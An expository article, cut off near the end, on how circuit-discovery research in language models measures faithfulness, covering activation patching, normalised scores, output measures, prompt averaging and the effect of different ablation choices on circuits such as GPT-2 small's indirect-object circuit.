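# Faithfulness as a metric for circuit discovery in language models: what it measures and what it can hide

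## What a circuit is and how one is found

A circuit is a small part of a neural network's computation that accounts for one of the network's behaviours. In a language model the behaviour is usually narrow, such as completing a sentence with the right name or making a verb agree with its subject. Circuit discovery is part of mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer trained networks into algorithms a person can follow. Even a small language model has too many interacting parts to study all at once, so researchers look for a subset that accounts for the behaviour and study that instead. This only makes sense if the subset behaves like the full model. Researchers call this property faithfulness, and they measure it by disabling everything outside the circuit and checking how much of the behaviour remains.

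### The model as a graph

The language models in this research are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer contains two kinds of component. Attention heads move information between token positions, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) block then processes the information at each position separately. At the end, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score called a logit. The higher a token's logit, the higher the probability the model assigns to it as the next token.

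Components in a transformer add their outputs to a running total, which Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. At any depth, this total is the sum of the original token vectors and the outputs of all earlier components. A head in layer 9 takes the sum as its input, so it receives the output of a head in layer 2 as directly as that of a head in layer 8. Because the input is a sum, an experimenter can change one term without changing the others. Each term is called an edge, meaning one component's output as it enters a particular later component.

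GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, is still the common test bed for circuit methods. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) counts 32,491 edges in it. The model has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads and one MLP block. Each head has three separate inputs: a query and a key, which together determine the positions it draws on, and a value, which determines what it copies from them. When each input is counted separately, 31,320 edges end at attention heads, 1,014 at MLP blocks, and 157 at the final output. Those 157 come from the 156 heads and MLP blocks and from the token vectors, one edge each.

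The total number of edges depends on how finely researchers divide the model. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, count 32,923 edges in the same network because they add three links inside each of the 144 heads. Other researchers work with whole heads, single neurons, or a separate copy of each head for every token position. The size of a circuit "with 1% of the edges" therefore depends on which division the researchers chose. The number of edges also grows roughly with the square of the number of components. CodeLlama-13B, a code-writing model about a hundred times the size of GPT-2 small, has 3.88 million edges.

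### Tasks and prompt pairs

Researchers turn a vague behaviour such as "finding the right name" into a task they can experiment on by choosing a dataset of prompts and a measure of the model's output. The most studied task is indirect object identification, in which the model receives a prompt such as "When Mary and John went to the store ..." and should continue with "Mary". The usual measure is the logit difference, here the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John". GPT-2 small does this task well. Over 100,000 such prompts, its logit difference averages 3.56, and the right name gets the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

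Each of these clean prompts has a corrupted version that is nearly identical but has a different right answer or none. Hanna and colleagues change the second "John" to a third name such as "Sally", so that "Mary" and "John" are about equally good continuations. Conmy and colleagues change all the names, so that Alice and Bob go to the store and Charlie gives something away.

The choice of corrupted prompt affects which edges appear important. A transformer processes text from left to right, so if only the second "John" changes, every internal signal before that word is the same in both versions. An edge that only carries the name "Mary" from its place near the start then shows no difference between the two prompts and appears unimportant. If all the names change, the same edge does matter. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, argue that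 the corrupted prompt largely defines the task. If the corruption swaps a name for a random one, they note, the task becomes choosing the right name over a random name, which is different from simply producing the right name. The circuit is not meant to explain anything the two prompts have in common, such as the grammar that makes a name the natural next word.

Corrupted prompts also give researchers a way to switch an edge off. The technique is activation patching, which Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe as overwriting some of a model's internal signals during a run with signals stored from a run on a different input, then observing the output. To test a whole circuit, one runs the model on the clean prompt and patches every edge outside the circuit at once. The input to a component v is then

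input(v) = Σ [ k(u,v) · z(u) + (1 − k(u,v)) · z′(u) ]

where the sum runs over all earlier components u, k(u,v) is 1 if the circuit keeps the edge from u to v and 0 if it doesn't, z(u) is the output of u on the present run, and z′(u) is its output on the corrupted prompt. With every edge kept, this is an ordinary run on the clean prompt. With none kept, it is a run on the corrupted one. In between, z(u) need not equal the clean value, since u may itself have received some corrupted inputs. (Some researchers patch in averages or zeros instead of signals from a corrupted prompt.)

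### The indirect-object circuit of 2022

The best-known circuit in a language model is the one Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) found for this task in GPT-2 small, in *Interpretability in the Wild*. They found it largely by hand, working backwards from the output. They first looked for heads with a direct effect on the logit difference, then for heads that feed those heads, and so on. They used path patching, a variant of activation patching that changes a head's output only along chosen routes, so that its influence through other heads doesn't distort the measurement.

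The algorithm they describe has three steps: find the names in the sentence, discard any name that occurs twice, and output the remaining name. Duplicate-token heads, active at the second "John", attend to the first "John" and signal that the name has appeared before. S-inhibition heads (S for the subject, John) carry this signal to the end of the sentence, where it makes the name-mover heads attend less to "John". The name movers copy the name they attend to, which is now mostly "Mary". Previous-token heads and induction heads produce the repetition signal by a second route.

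Two other groups of heads fit this simple account less well. Negative name movers make the right answer less likely. Wang and colleagues speculate that they make the model less confident and so reduce its loss when it is wrong. Backup name movers normally do little, but they take over when the ordinary name movers are off. When the researchers disabled all the ordinary name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5%.

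The full circuit has 26 of the model's 144 heads. It leaves all the MLP blocks in place, so it explains the routing of information between positions rather than everything the model does with it. Wang and colleagues judged it by three criteria:

- Faithfulness: the circuit performs the task about as well as the full model. Its logit difference fell short of the model's 3.56 by 0.46, so it kept 87% of the performance.
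- Completeness: the circuit leaves out nothing the model uses for the task. They checked whether circuit and model still behave alike after losing the same heads, and the circuit failed the hardest of these checks.
- Minimality: the circuit contains nothing irrelevant. Each head in it made a difference of at least 1% of the original logit difference once the researchers had removed a suitable set of other heads.

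The researchers had good reason not to rely on faithfulness alone. A smaller circuit was about as faithful as the full one, even though it left out the backup and negative heads, which they already knew mattered.

Language-processing researchers used the word "faithful" well before anyone applied it to circuits. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, trace the term, as far as they know, to a 1985 paper by Harrington and colleagues, and credit a 2016 paper by Ribeiro and colleagues with reinforcing it. They distinguish a faithful explanation, which accurately reflects how the model reached its output, from a plausible one, which convinces people. A system that has learned to imitate human-written explanations may produce very plausible ones with no guarantee that they are faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that the worst case may be a judge relying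 on such an explanation of a model's prediction about reoffending. They also urge researchers to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, since any explanation simpler than the model will depart from it somewhere.

A circuit is faithful in a narrower, more mechanical sense if the output stays the same when the rest of the model carries the wrong information. Connecting this to the broader sense requires assuming that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process, an assumption Jacovi and Goldberg found behind many tests of this kind. If a circuit's outputs differ from the model's, we can fairly safely conclude that the circuit doesn't fully account for what the model does. Inferring the same reasoning from the same outputs is much less safe, but anyone who reads a high faithfulness score as evidence about the mechanism, meaning the computation the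 model actually uses, relies on that inference.

### Finding circuits automatically

Hand analysis on the scale of the 2022 circuit is slow, and most later work automates the search. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, set out the procedure that has become standard:

1. Compute an attribution score for every edge on every prompt, an estimate of how much the output depends on that edge.
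2. Average each edge's scores over the dataset.
3. Rank the edges and keep the smallest set of top edges that reaches a target, generally at least 80% of the full model's performance.
4. Test the resulting circuit on prompts that played no part in finding it.

The fourth step is relatively recent. In *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (2024), Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues described using separate test prompts as a departure from convention, because earlier researchers had evaluated methods on the same examples they used to find the circuits.

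Methods differ mainly in how they identify which edges matter. The most direct method is activation patching, which gives one edge at a time its corrupted value, runs the model, and records the change in the output measure. This measures each edge's actual effect, but it requires a separate run for every edge, which for GPT-2 small means more than 32,000 runs per prompt pair.

ACDC, Conmy and colleagues' method, uses patching in a greedy search. It starts with the whole graph, works from the output back towards the input, and permanently removes an edge if doing so changes the model's predictions by less than a chosen threshold. It therefore tests each edge with all earlier removals in place, and in one case the order of testing affected the result. On indirect object identification, ACDC recovered the negative name movers only at very small thresholds, at which it also included many heads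 outside the 2022 circuit.

Edge attribution patching (EAP) replaces the thousands of runs with an estimate. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, multiply the change in an edge's signal, z′(u) − z(u), by the gradient of the output measure, which is how steeply the measure responds to small changes in that signal. Scoring every edge takes only two forward passes and one backward pass. The estimate can be poor. For example, on a task about completing Python documentation, it correlated only weakly with true patching effects (R² = 0.27). But across three tasks, EAP recovered hand-found circuits better overall than ACDC did.

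EAP can underrate an edge because the gradient can be near zero at the clean prompt even when a larger change to the edge would alter the output substantially. Hanna and colleagues' EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) therefore averages the gradient over several blends of the clean and corrupted inputs (five in their experiments). On six tasks in GPT-2 small, EAP-IG's circuits were at least as faithful as EAP's, and they were far more faithful on subject-verb agreement and on naming a word's category. EAP-IG is now one of the most widely used ways of scoring edges.

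Another way to find a circuit is to learn a mask over all the edges instead of scoring each edge separately. Edge Pruning, by Bhaskar and colleagues, gives each edge a number from 0 (corrupted signal) to 1 (clean signal). It adjusts all the numbers together to keep the output close to the full model's while bringing as many of them as possible to 0. This accounts for how edges interact, which scoring them one at a time can't do. On a varied set of indirect-object prompts, Edge Pruning found circuits with 2.65 times fewer edges than the next-best method at equal faithfulness.

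Mueller and colleagues compared methods across four tasks, on models up to Llama-3.1 8B, and found that attribution methods and learned masks performed best. A competition on the same benchmark later that year made a little more progress. According to *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), combining several methods and filtering out components whose contribution was unstable worked particularly well.

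Most of this work assumes that each function of the model has a unique, or nearly unique, mechanism behind it. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) call this the functional anisotropy hypothesis in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*. Averaging scores over a dataset adds a related assumption, that the model uses the same mechanism for every prompt. If one edge scores 0.4 on half the prompts and 0 on the rest, while another scores 0.2 on every prompt, both average 0.2 and rank equally, although the first pattern may well mean that the model handles the two halves differently. ACDC and learned masks don't rank averaged scores, but they make the same assumption because they judge candidate circuits by their average error over the dataset. As Rai and colleagues point out, no step in the procedure checks whether the model processes all the examples in the same way, and the procedure returns a single circuit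 even if it doesn't.

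## Computing a faithfulness score

A faithfulness score rests on three measurements of the same model: one with the full model, one with only the circuit, and one with the empty circuit, in which every edge carries its corrupted signal. To measure the circuit, Hanna and colleagues patch every edge outside it, as in the input formula given earlier. For one prompt pair the whole procedure takes three runs:

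1. Run the model on the corrupted prompt, store every component's output, and record the output measure m. This gives m(∅), the value for the empty circuit.
2. Run the model on the clean prompt without any patching and record m(G), where G is the full graph.
3. Run it on the clean prompt again, with the stored signals on every edge outside the circuit C, and record m(C).

The right and wrong answers are those of the clean prompt throughout. On the indirect-object task, m(∅) therefore still compares "Mary" with "John", even if neither name is a sensible continuation of the corrupted prompt. (Researchers who ablate with averages or zeros need a separate run for m(∅).)

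The score is

faithfulness(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(G) − m(∅))

The score's denominator is how much the output changes when the whole model receives clean instead of corrupted information. The numerator is how much of that change the circuit produces alone. Suppose the logit difference is 3.5 for the full model, −0.5 for the empty circuit and 2.9 for the circuit. The circuit recovers 3.4 of a possible 4.0, so its score is 0.85. Hanna and colleagues aimed for at least this score with 1–2% of the edges.

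The meaning of a middling score depends on the empty circuit's logit difference, m(∅). With "Sally" in place of the second "John", m(∅) is near 0, so a circuit that scores 0.5 still favours the right name by half the full model's margin. In Hanna and colleagues' capital-city task, the model must name a capital's country. The corrupted prompt uses a different capital, whose country counts as the wrong answer, so the empty circuit favours the wrong answer. If the full model has a logit difference of 4 and the empty circuit −4, a circuit that scores 0.5 has a logit difference of 0 and favours neither country.

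### Scores above 1 and below 0

The score can fall below 0 or above 1. If the denominator is positive, a score above 1 means the circuit favours the right answer more strongly than the full model does, and a score below 0 means it does worse than the empty circuit. For example, a circuit that Rai and colleagues found for addition in Llama-3.1-8B scored −0.17 on an unrelated task, recalling which object is in which box.

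A common cause of a score above 1 is that the circuit lacks components that work against the right answer, such as the negative name movers in GPT-2 small, so such a score is not necessarily better than a score of 1. Heimersheim and Nanda note that a circuit with half of the helpful components and none of the harmful ones may appear to recover all of the model's performance, or more. They call this an unsolved problem. It also affects scores near 1, because leaving out helpful components can offset leaving out harmful ones.

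Hanna and colleagues similarly warned that one of their own circuits might be missing important heads that lower performance. One version of EAP-IG found this 2,000-edge circuit for the task of naming a word's category. It was fully faithful, while circuits built from true patching effects scored lower. Partly to avoid such omissions, the researchers select edges by the absolute size of their attribution scores. Selecting the edges with the highest positive scores would give better-performing circuits, but would discard every edge that works against the answer.

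Whether overshoot is a fault depends on what the circuit is for. Mueller and colleagues separate two aims that researchers often mix. If the aim is to find components that improve performance, a higher score is better. If it is to explain everything the model does on the task, including what it does badly, the ideal score is exactly 1, and 1.2 is as far off as 0.8. Researchers making claims about the mechanism have the second aim and shouldn't cap scores at 1, since that would make a circuit that overshoots look perfect. *From Trait Vectors to Circuits* (2026), a study of refusal and sycophancy in language models, does not cap values above 100% and labels them overshoot.

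### The older percentage

The 87% that Wang and colleagues reported for their indirect-object circuit is not a score of this kind. It is simply m(C)/m(G), the percentage of the logit difference that the circuit recovers, with no empty circuit in the calculation. If r is this older ratio and b is m(∅)/m(G), the normalised score is

(r − b) / (1 − b)

The two scores agree when the empty circuit has a logit difference of 0 or when the circuit matches the model exactly. In the worked example above, they are close, at 0.83 and 0.85. But if the empty circuit had a logit difference of +2.0, because the corrupted prompt still contained clues to the right answer, the older ratio would stay at 0.83 while the normalised score fell to 0.60. Most of the logit difference counted in the older ratio's numerator would then be present without the circuit.

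A negative percentage means that the circuit prefers the wrong answer, but such a circuit can still have a positive normalised score. In the worked case, a circuit with a logit difference of −0.2 has a normalised score of 0.075 because the empty circuit's logit difference is even lower. Mueller and colleagues chose the normalised form because it gives both 0 and 1 a definite meaning. It is better for comparing tasks, but a reader can't compare an 87% from 2022 with a 0.87 from a recent paper without knowing m(∅).

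### Choosing the output measure

None of these formulas specifies m. The usual choice is the logit difference. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) notes that this equals the log-odds between the two answers. A logit difference of 3.5 means that the model assigns the right answer about 33 times the probability of the wrong one, and a difference of 2.9 means about 18 times. The circuit with a score of 0.85 has therefore lost almost half of the model's odds in favor of the right answer.

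The main argument for the logit difference is that it matches how a transformer builds its output, since the logits depend almost linearly on the sum in the residual stream. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of a hypothetical component that always lowers the logit of a repeated name by 1. This adds 1 to the logit difference however confident the model already is, but the effect on the probability depends on everything else in the run. Raising a logit by 2 can increase a probability by 1 percentage point in one case and by 40 in another.

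The logit difference leaves out anything that raises or lowers both answers' logits equally. On the indirect-object task, it therefore excludes the components that make the model predict a name rather than some other kind of word. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 small gives the right name an average probability of only 0.49. Most of the rest goes to words other than the two names, and a circuit could distribute that probability differently among those words without changing its score. Raising the right answer's logit also has the same effect on the score as lowering the wrong answer's by the same amount. When the corrupted signals push the model towards the wrong answer, general damage to the model can therefore lower that answer's logit and look like recovery. Heimersheim and Nanda advise checking the two answers' logits separately.

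The probability difference is the total probability of the right answers minus that of the wrong ones, which is convenient when there are many of each. In one of Hanna and colleagues' tasks, the model completes "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17", and they add up the probabilities of the endings 42 to 99 and subtract the probabilities of 00 to 41. Unlike the logit difference, this measure falls if probability moves to words that aren't answers. But it hardly changes once the model is confident. If the right and wrong answers together had all the probability, the same circuit from the worked case would score 0.96 on probability difference instead of 0.85.

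Probabilities near 0 are also a problem because they can barely fall further. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) argues that, for this kind of reason, probability can miss components with a negative effect. In its experiments on factual recall in GPT-2 XL, the MLP blocks at the last token of the subject's name appeared more important when measured by probability than by logit difference. The choice of measure can therefore change which parts of a model seem to matter, as well as the final score.

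The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the entire output of the circuit with that of the model:

KL = Σ p(t) · log( p(t) / q(t) )

where the sum runs over all tokens t in the vocabulary, p is the full model's probability and q is the circuit's. It is 0 when the two outputs are identical and positive otherwise. Conmy and colleagues prefer it to the logit difference because a circuit can't improve its result by overshooting. It also needs no right answer, so it works for any task. In exchange, it leaves out whether a departure from the model makes the answer better or worse, and it includes differences that have nothing to do with the task. If a circuit keeps the odds between "Mary" and "John" but moves probability from "the" to "a", its logit difference is perfect and its KL divergence is not.

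KL divergence can also become infinite when rounding turns very small probabilities into exact zeros. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) had this problem with Pythia-160M in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*.

Papers often report KL divergence without rescaling it. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) uses the raw divergence at the last position as its faithfulness measure and reports the circuit's accuracy separately. A faithfulness of 0.1 then means a close match, whereas a normalised score of 0.1 means near-total failure. Setting m to the negative of the divergence converts KL to the usual scale. Since m(G) is then 0, the score becomes 1 − KL(C)/KL(∅), which never exceeds 1.

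Accuracy, the share of prompts on which the right answer ranks first, is the coarsest measure in common use. A circuit whose logit difference fell from 3.5 to 0.1 on every prompt would still give the right name the higher logit every time. Heimersheim and Nanda think accuracy can suit a final check of a finished circuit, but not the search for one, because many components contribute to the answer without any one of them changing it. They recommend computing several measures, which takes little effort, and trusting the logit difference most when the results conflict. Mueller and colleagues also use the logit difference, but note that no measure is perfect and that the choice of measure partly defines the task.

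### Averaging over prompts

A circuit study uses hundreds of prompts or more, and researchers combine them in two ways. One is to average m over all the prompts first and compute a single score from the averages (the ratio of means). The other is to compute a score for each prompt and average the scores (the mean of ratios). The results can differ enormously. Here are three prompts on which the empty circuit has a logit difference of 0:

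| Prompt | Full model | Circuit | Score on this prompt | Circuit minus full model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.0 | 3.6 | 0.9 | −0.4 |
| B | 3.0 | 2.7 | 0.9 | −0.3 |
| C | 0.1 | 1.0 | 10 | +0.9 |

The ratio of means is 7.3/7.1, or about 1.03, while the mean of ratios is about 3.9. Nearly all of the difference comes from prompt C, where the full model gives the competing answers nearly equal scores, so the denominator is only 0.1.

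The ratio of means is a weighted average of the single-prompt scores, with each prompt weighted by its denominator. Prompt C gets 1.4% of the weight instead of a third, which keeps the result reasonable. But 1.03 is still misleading. It looks like a closer match than the 0.9 on either ordinary prompt because the overshoot on C cancels the shortfalls on A and B.

Both conventions are in current use. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) takes the ratio of means, as did Wang and colleagues and Hanna and colleagues. *Same Task, Different Circuits* (2025), a study of models that process both images and text, averages the ratios. According to that paper, the normalisation typically keeps the score between 0 and 1. That may be true for most prompts, but a single prompt like C can push the average outside that range.

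Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, tested the 2022 indirect-object circuit much as Wang and colleagues had, replacing the heads outside the circuit with averages and computing the older percentage. Computing the percentage for each prompt and then averaging gave substantially higher results than taking the ratio of means. Prompts that name the giver first ("John and Mary … John gave") also scored consistently higher than prompts that name the receiver first.

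The single-prompt percentages varied widely, with a few in the tens of thousands. Even the interquartile range, which covers the middle half of the prompts, was up to 50 percentage points wide. Miller and colleagues concluded that the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual prompts. They worry that the average match comes partly from very high scores on some prompts offsetting very low ones on others. They argue that an ideal circuit would score similarly on every prompt, and that researchers should report the worst case as well as the average.

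### Why single prompts vary so much

Wu and colleagues replied in 2026 that most of this variation is harmless. They work with unfaithfulness, the distance between the score and 1:

U = |m(C) − m(G)| / |m(G) − m(∅)|

Wu and colleagues found that U varied greatly between prompts even when each prompt had its own circuit, all of the same target size. The variation therefore does not come only from choosing a circuit's edges by averaging over many prompts, which suits some prompts better than others. In their main example, GPT-2 small chooses a verb after phrases such as "The books from the tables". Most prompts had a low U with circuits of about 826 edges, but prompt 78 had a U of about 20.

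Prompt 78 also shows how erratic a single-prompt score can be. Its U was 0.267 with a circuit of 31 edges and rose to around 80 in larger circuits. Wu and colleagues explain that a very small circuit can match the model on one input by coincidence while computing something quite different in general. To reduce this noise, they assign each circuit size the worst U found at that size or any larger one, which they call pessimistic unfaithfulness.

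The central evidence is a pair of rank correlations, which measure whether two quantities tend to rise and fall together. Across prompts, pessimistic unfaithfulness tended to be highest where the denominator |m(G) − m(∅)| was smallest, while the raw gap |m(C) − m(G)| tended to be larger where the denominator was larger. So the worst scores came from prompts on which the model itself barely responded to the change from corrupted to clean input, not from those on which the circuit and model differed most. The correlation with the raw gap is more informative, because dividing by a small number tends to produce the other correlation anyway.

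This leaves a question. If the raw gap shrank in proportion to the denominator, U would be the same everywhere. Why does the gap shrink more slowly? Wu and colleagues' answer is a pattern they call selective contribution scaling. They score edges with a variant of EAP-IG whose scores can be read as contributions: over any set of edges that is necessary and sufficient to produce the output, the scores add up to the model's total response. For each prompt they rank the edges by absolute score and compute

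μ = Σ ℓ · u(ℓ)

where u(ℓ) is the share of the total absolute score that belongs to the edge at rank ℓ. A high μ means that the contributions are spread over many edges instead of being concentrated in a few.

Three further correlations link μ to the score. Prompts with a weaker response tended to have a higher μ. When μ was higher, a circuit of a given size tended to contain a smaller share of the total score, and circuits with a smaller share tended to have worse unfaithfulness. Wu and colleagues infer that when the model responds more strongly, the most important edges contribute much more, while the long tail of minor edges contributes about the same. On a weak prompt, the contribution of the minor edges that a small circuit leaves out is therefore large relative to the response.

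If the edges' contributions added up and all had the same sign, a circuit could never recover more than the full model's response, and U could not exceed 1. A U as high as 20 therefore requires edges with opposing effects, or interactions that a sum doesn't capture. On prompt C in the table, for example, the circuit's edges might contribute +1.0 and the omitted edges −0.9. The model's response would then be 0.1, and the circuit's score would be 1.0/0.1 = 10.

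Wu and colleagues repeated the analysis for all their templates (sentence patterns) on three tasks, in GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M, with a range of circuit sizes. The trends mostly held, including for circuits found by averaging within a template. Many individual correlations were not statistically significant, which they attribute to templates where every prompt already had a low U. There were exceptions among very small circuits and in one template with only 11 prompts. On the task about years, the raw gap rose and then fell as the response grew, so for that comparison they kept only prompts in the lower 70% of each template's range.

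Wu and colleagues didn't test the hand-found circuit that Miller and colleagues examined, but a near-zero denominator inflates any ratio. For a circuit with an ordinary logit difference of 2 to score 20,000%, the full model's logit difference must be 0.01. This convincingly explains the extreme outliers and much of the difference between the two averages. It also supports Wu and colleagues' preference for the ratio of means, which gives little weight to prompts where the full model's logit difference is near zero. They add that the ratio of means suits discovery methods that average edge scores over a dataset, because those methods explain the model's summed response.

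The reply explains less of the spread among ordinary prompts. On a typical prompt for this task, 50 percentage points correspond to about 1.8 logits. Near-zero denominators probably affect too few prompts to widen the middle half that much. Selective contribution scaling may account for part of the spread, because it also lowers scores on moderately weak prompts, but rank correlations don't show how much. Miller and colleagues also found wide variation in a circuit for completing Python documentation, where they measured the probability of the right answer without dividing it by anything. Small denominators can't cause that variation, although the full model's confidence presumably also varies from prompt to prompt.

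The ratio of means doesn't solve the balancing problem either, since overshoot on some prompts can still cancel shortfall on others. Taking the size of the gap on each prompt before averaging prevents this. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) therefore defines faithfulness as the average absolute or squared difference between the model's result and the circuit's. In the table, the absolute gaps add up to 1.6, and dividing by the full model's total of 7.1 gives an average error of 23%, compared with the 3% implied by the ratio of means. Prompt C still has the largest gap, but it no longer overwhelms the others.

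The same approach makes Miller and colleagues' worst case usable. The worst single-prompt ratio usually comes from a prompt on which the model was nearly undecided, while the largest raw gap identifies a prompt on which the circuit and the model really do behave differently. The nearly undecided cases may still be worth examining separately. On prompt C, the full model gives the right answer odds of about 1.1 to 1 and the circuit gives it 2.7 to 1, which matters to anyone trying to explain why the model is undecided. If researchers publish m(G), m(∅) and m(C) for every prompt, readers can calculate any of these figures themselves.

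## Choosing what replaces the rest of the model

To measure a circuit, researchers must replace the signals outside it. The runs described so far used signals from a corrupted prompt, but researchers also use averages, zeros, random noise and learned constants. The choice affects both m(C) and m(∅), and it can change the same circuit's score from 0.64 to 0.96.

### Six choices in every ablation

Miller and colleagues list six choices that researchers make, knowingly or not, when they test a circuit by ablation:

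1. Granularity: how finely they divide the model, for example into whole heads or into separate query, key and value inputs.
2. Component type: whether they ablate nodes (a component's whole output), edges, or branches (complete paths from input to output).
3. Value: what they put in place of the original signal.
4. Token positions: whether they treat all positions alike or distinguish the positions at which the circuit uses each head.
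5. Direction: whether they run the clean prompt and destroy information, or run the corrupted prompt and restore it.
6. Set: whether they change the circuit itself or everything outside it.

Miller and colleagues compared seven well-known studies and found that no two had made the same six choices.

The direction of patching and the set being patched together determine what a test can show. If researchers run the corrupted prompt and restore clean signals in the circuit's components, the right answer may return partly because those signals also travel along edges outside the circuit. Running the clean prompt and ablating everything outside the circuit, as in the three-run procedure, blocks those routes.

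The component type matters for a similar reason. Ablating a node changes what every later component receives from it, while ablating an edge changes this for only one later component. A test that keeps or removes whole nodes therefore leaves intact many connections that the circuit doesn't include. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* measured the effect on a task in which Pythia models copy a sequence of tokens. Keeping all the outgoing edges of any component with at least one edge in the circuit gave accuracy up to 85 percentage points higher than keeping only the circuit's own edges. Branches are even more specific than edges, but their number grows exponentially with the number of layers, so testing them is rarely practical.

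### What each replacement deletes and keeps

Zero ablation deletes everything a signal carries, including what is the same on every prompt. On the indirect-object task, that includes the information that the sentence should continue with a name. But *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) notes that there is no reason to expect zero to be a component's neutral state. If a component adds the same large vector on every prompt and later layers have adapted to it, removing it disturbs those layers even though the vector carried no information about the prompt.

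Zero ablation can make a circuit look either better or worse. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) studies several ways to ablate everything outside a circuit. Its circuit preserved the model's prediction in 33% of cases under zero ablation but in only 3% under resampling. Components outside a circuit often push against the right answer, and zeroing them removes this opposition. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, zero ablation instead made circuits look worse, reducing those of the larger models to near-chance accuracy.

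That study also shows that the choice of replacement can affect whether researchers see an effect. The researchers were looking for edges specialised for rare or common tokens. Under resampling, the edges found for only one frequency range raised accuracy in that range by 1.6 to 2.9 percentage points more than in the others. Under zero ablation, this advantage was at most 1.2 points, so they attributed the advantage to resampling. They may be right, but a circuit that performs close to chance has little room to show an advantage.

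Noise ablation usually adds random noise to the token vectors of the clean prompt and uses the resulting signals as replacements. This removes only some of the information, because the noisy signals still depend on the clean prompt. Like zeros, they can also lie well outside the range the model normally produces.

Resample ablation takes the signal from another prompt, usually the corrupted one. It deletes what differs between the two prompts and keeps what they share. It also inserts the other prompt's information, which can actively favour a wrong answer. Miller and colleagues found a clear case in Pythia-2.8B, on prompts that ask which of three sports an athlete plays. With every signal replaced by an average, the model was right about a third of the time, as it would be by guessing. With every signal taken from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport, it was never right, and neither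 was the circuit they were testing. (The researchers who found that circuit had wanted to locate where the model recalls the fact, and hadn't claimed that it was complete.)

Mean ablation replaces a component's output with its average over a set of prompts. This removes what varies across the set and keeps what is constant, without inserting any one prompt's answer. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) prefers it to patching from a paired prompt because it leads to much more complete circuits. Patching misses a component whose signal differs from pair to pair but not within a pair. For example, if the two prompts in each pair name the giver and receiver in the same order, patching can't reveal a head that registers only that order, but averaging over prompts with both orders can. The paper also acknowledges that the average may be a signal the model never produces,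 that mean ablation can affect performance unpredictably, and that it removes variation the model may need.

### Retesting the indirect-object circuit

Wang and colleagues reported that their circuit recovered 87% of the logit difference, which they measured by replacing whole heads with averages and distinguishing between token positions. But their claim was about edges, meaning which heads send information to which others and where in the sentence. Miller and colleagues therefore tested the edges directly, still using averages and specific positions, and found a median score across prompts of well over 100%.

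This median isn't directly comparable with the 87%, which is a ratio of means, but edge ablation also scored substantially higher than node ablation in Miller and colleagues' own experiment. So on this task, the extra connections that survive node ablation seem, on balance, to push the model away from the right answer, whereas in the copying task they helped.

Other changes also affected the score. Resampling gave lower scores than averaging, although the difference was statistically significant only for node ablation. Ablating at every token position, regardless of which positions the circuit specifies, consistently lowered the score. Averaging over more prompts raised it. Miller and colleagues point out that if Wang and colleagues had seen a result above 100% or below 0%, they would have trusted their circuit much less and might have chosen different edges.

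*Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) gives normalised scores for eight circuits under three replacements. Each score is normalised using the empty circuit under the same replacement. The last column shows optimal ablation, which uses learned constants and is discussed again at the end of this section.

| Task and circuit | Mean | Resample | Optimal |
|---|---|---|---|
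| Indirect object, found by hand (26 heads) | 0.956 | 0.644 | 0.906 |
| Indirect object, ACDC (402 edges) | 1.167 | 0.887 | 0.869 |
| Indirect object, EAP-IG (6,498 edges) | 0.987 | 0.905 | 0.985 |
| Indirect object, Edge Pruning (256–268 edges) | 1.486 | 1.002 | 0.971 |
| Python documentation, found by hand (8 heads) | 1.017 | 0.765 | 0.998 |
| Python documentation, ACDC (129 edges) | 0.729 | 0.918 | 1.006 |
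| Python documentation, ACDC (52 edges) | 0.990 | 0.866 | 0.898 |
| Python documentation, EAP-IG (500 edges) | 0.651 | 0.842 | 1.043 |

Changing the ablation changes the circuits' ranking as well as their scores. If 1 is the ideal score, the Edge Pruning circuit is the worst of the four indirect-object circuits under mean ablation and the best under resampling. The two ACDC circuits for Python documentation also change places. This is partly because, for both EAP-IG and Edge Pruning, the researchers chose the smallest circuit they had tested that scored at least 0.85 under resampling. But researchers normally select the circuits they publish under one ablation too, and those circuits may score very differently under another.

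### When the ablation decides which edges belong

Nobody knows the true circuit in a trained model, so it is hard to tell which of two conflicting scores is right. Miller and colleagues therefore used models made with Tracr, a tool that compiles a short program into a transformer's weights. One of these, X-Proportion, reads a string of letters and, at each position, outputs the proportion of letters so far that are "x". For the string y, x, z, x, w the outputs are 0, 0.5, 0.333, 0.5 and 0.4.

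Only two components contribute to the output. An MLP block marks which letters are "x", and an attention head in the next layer averages those marks over the positions up to the current one. To do this, the head needs the position of each letter, which it gets through a direct edge from the input.

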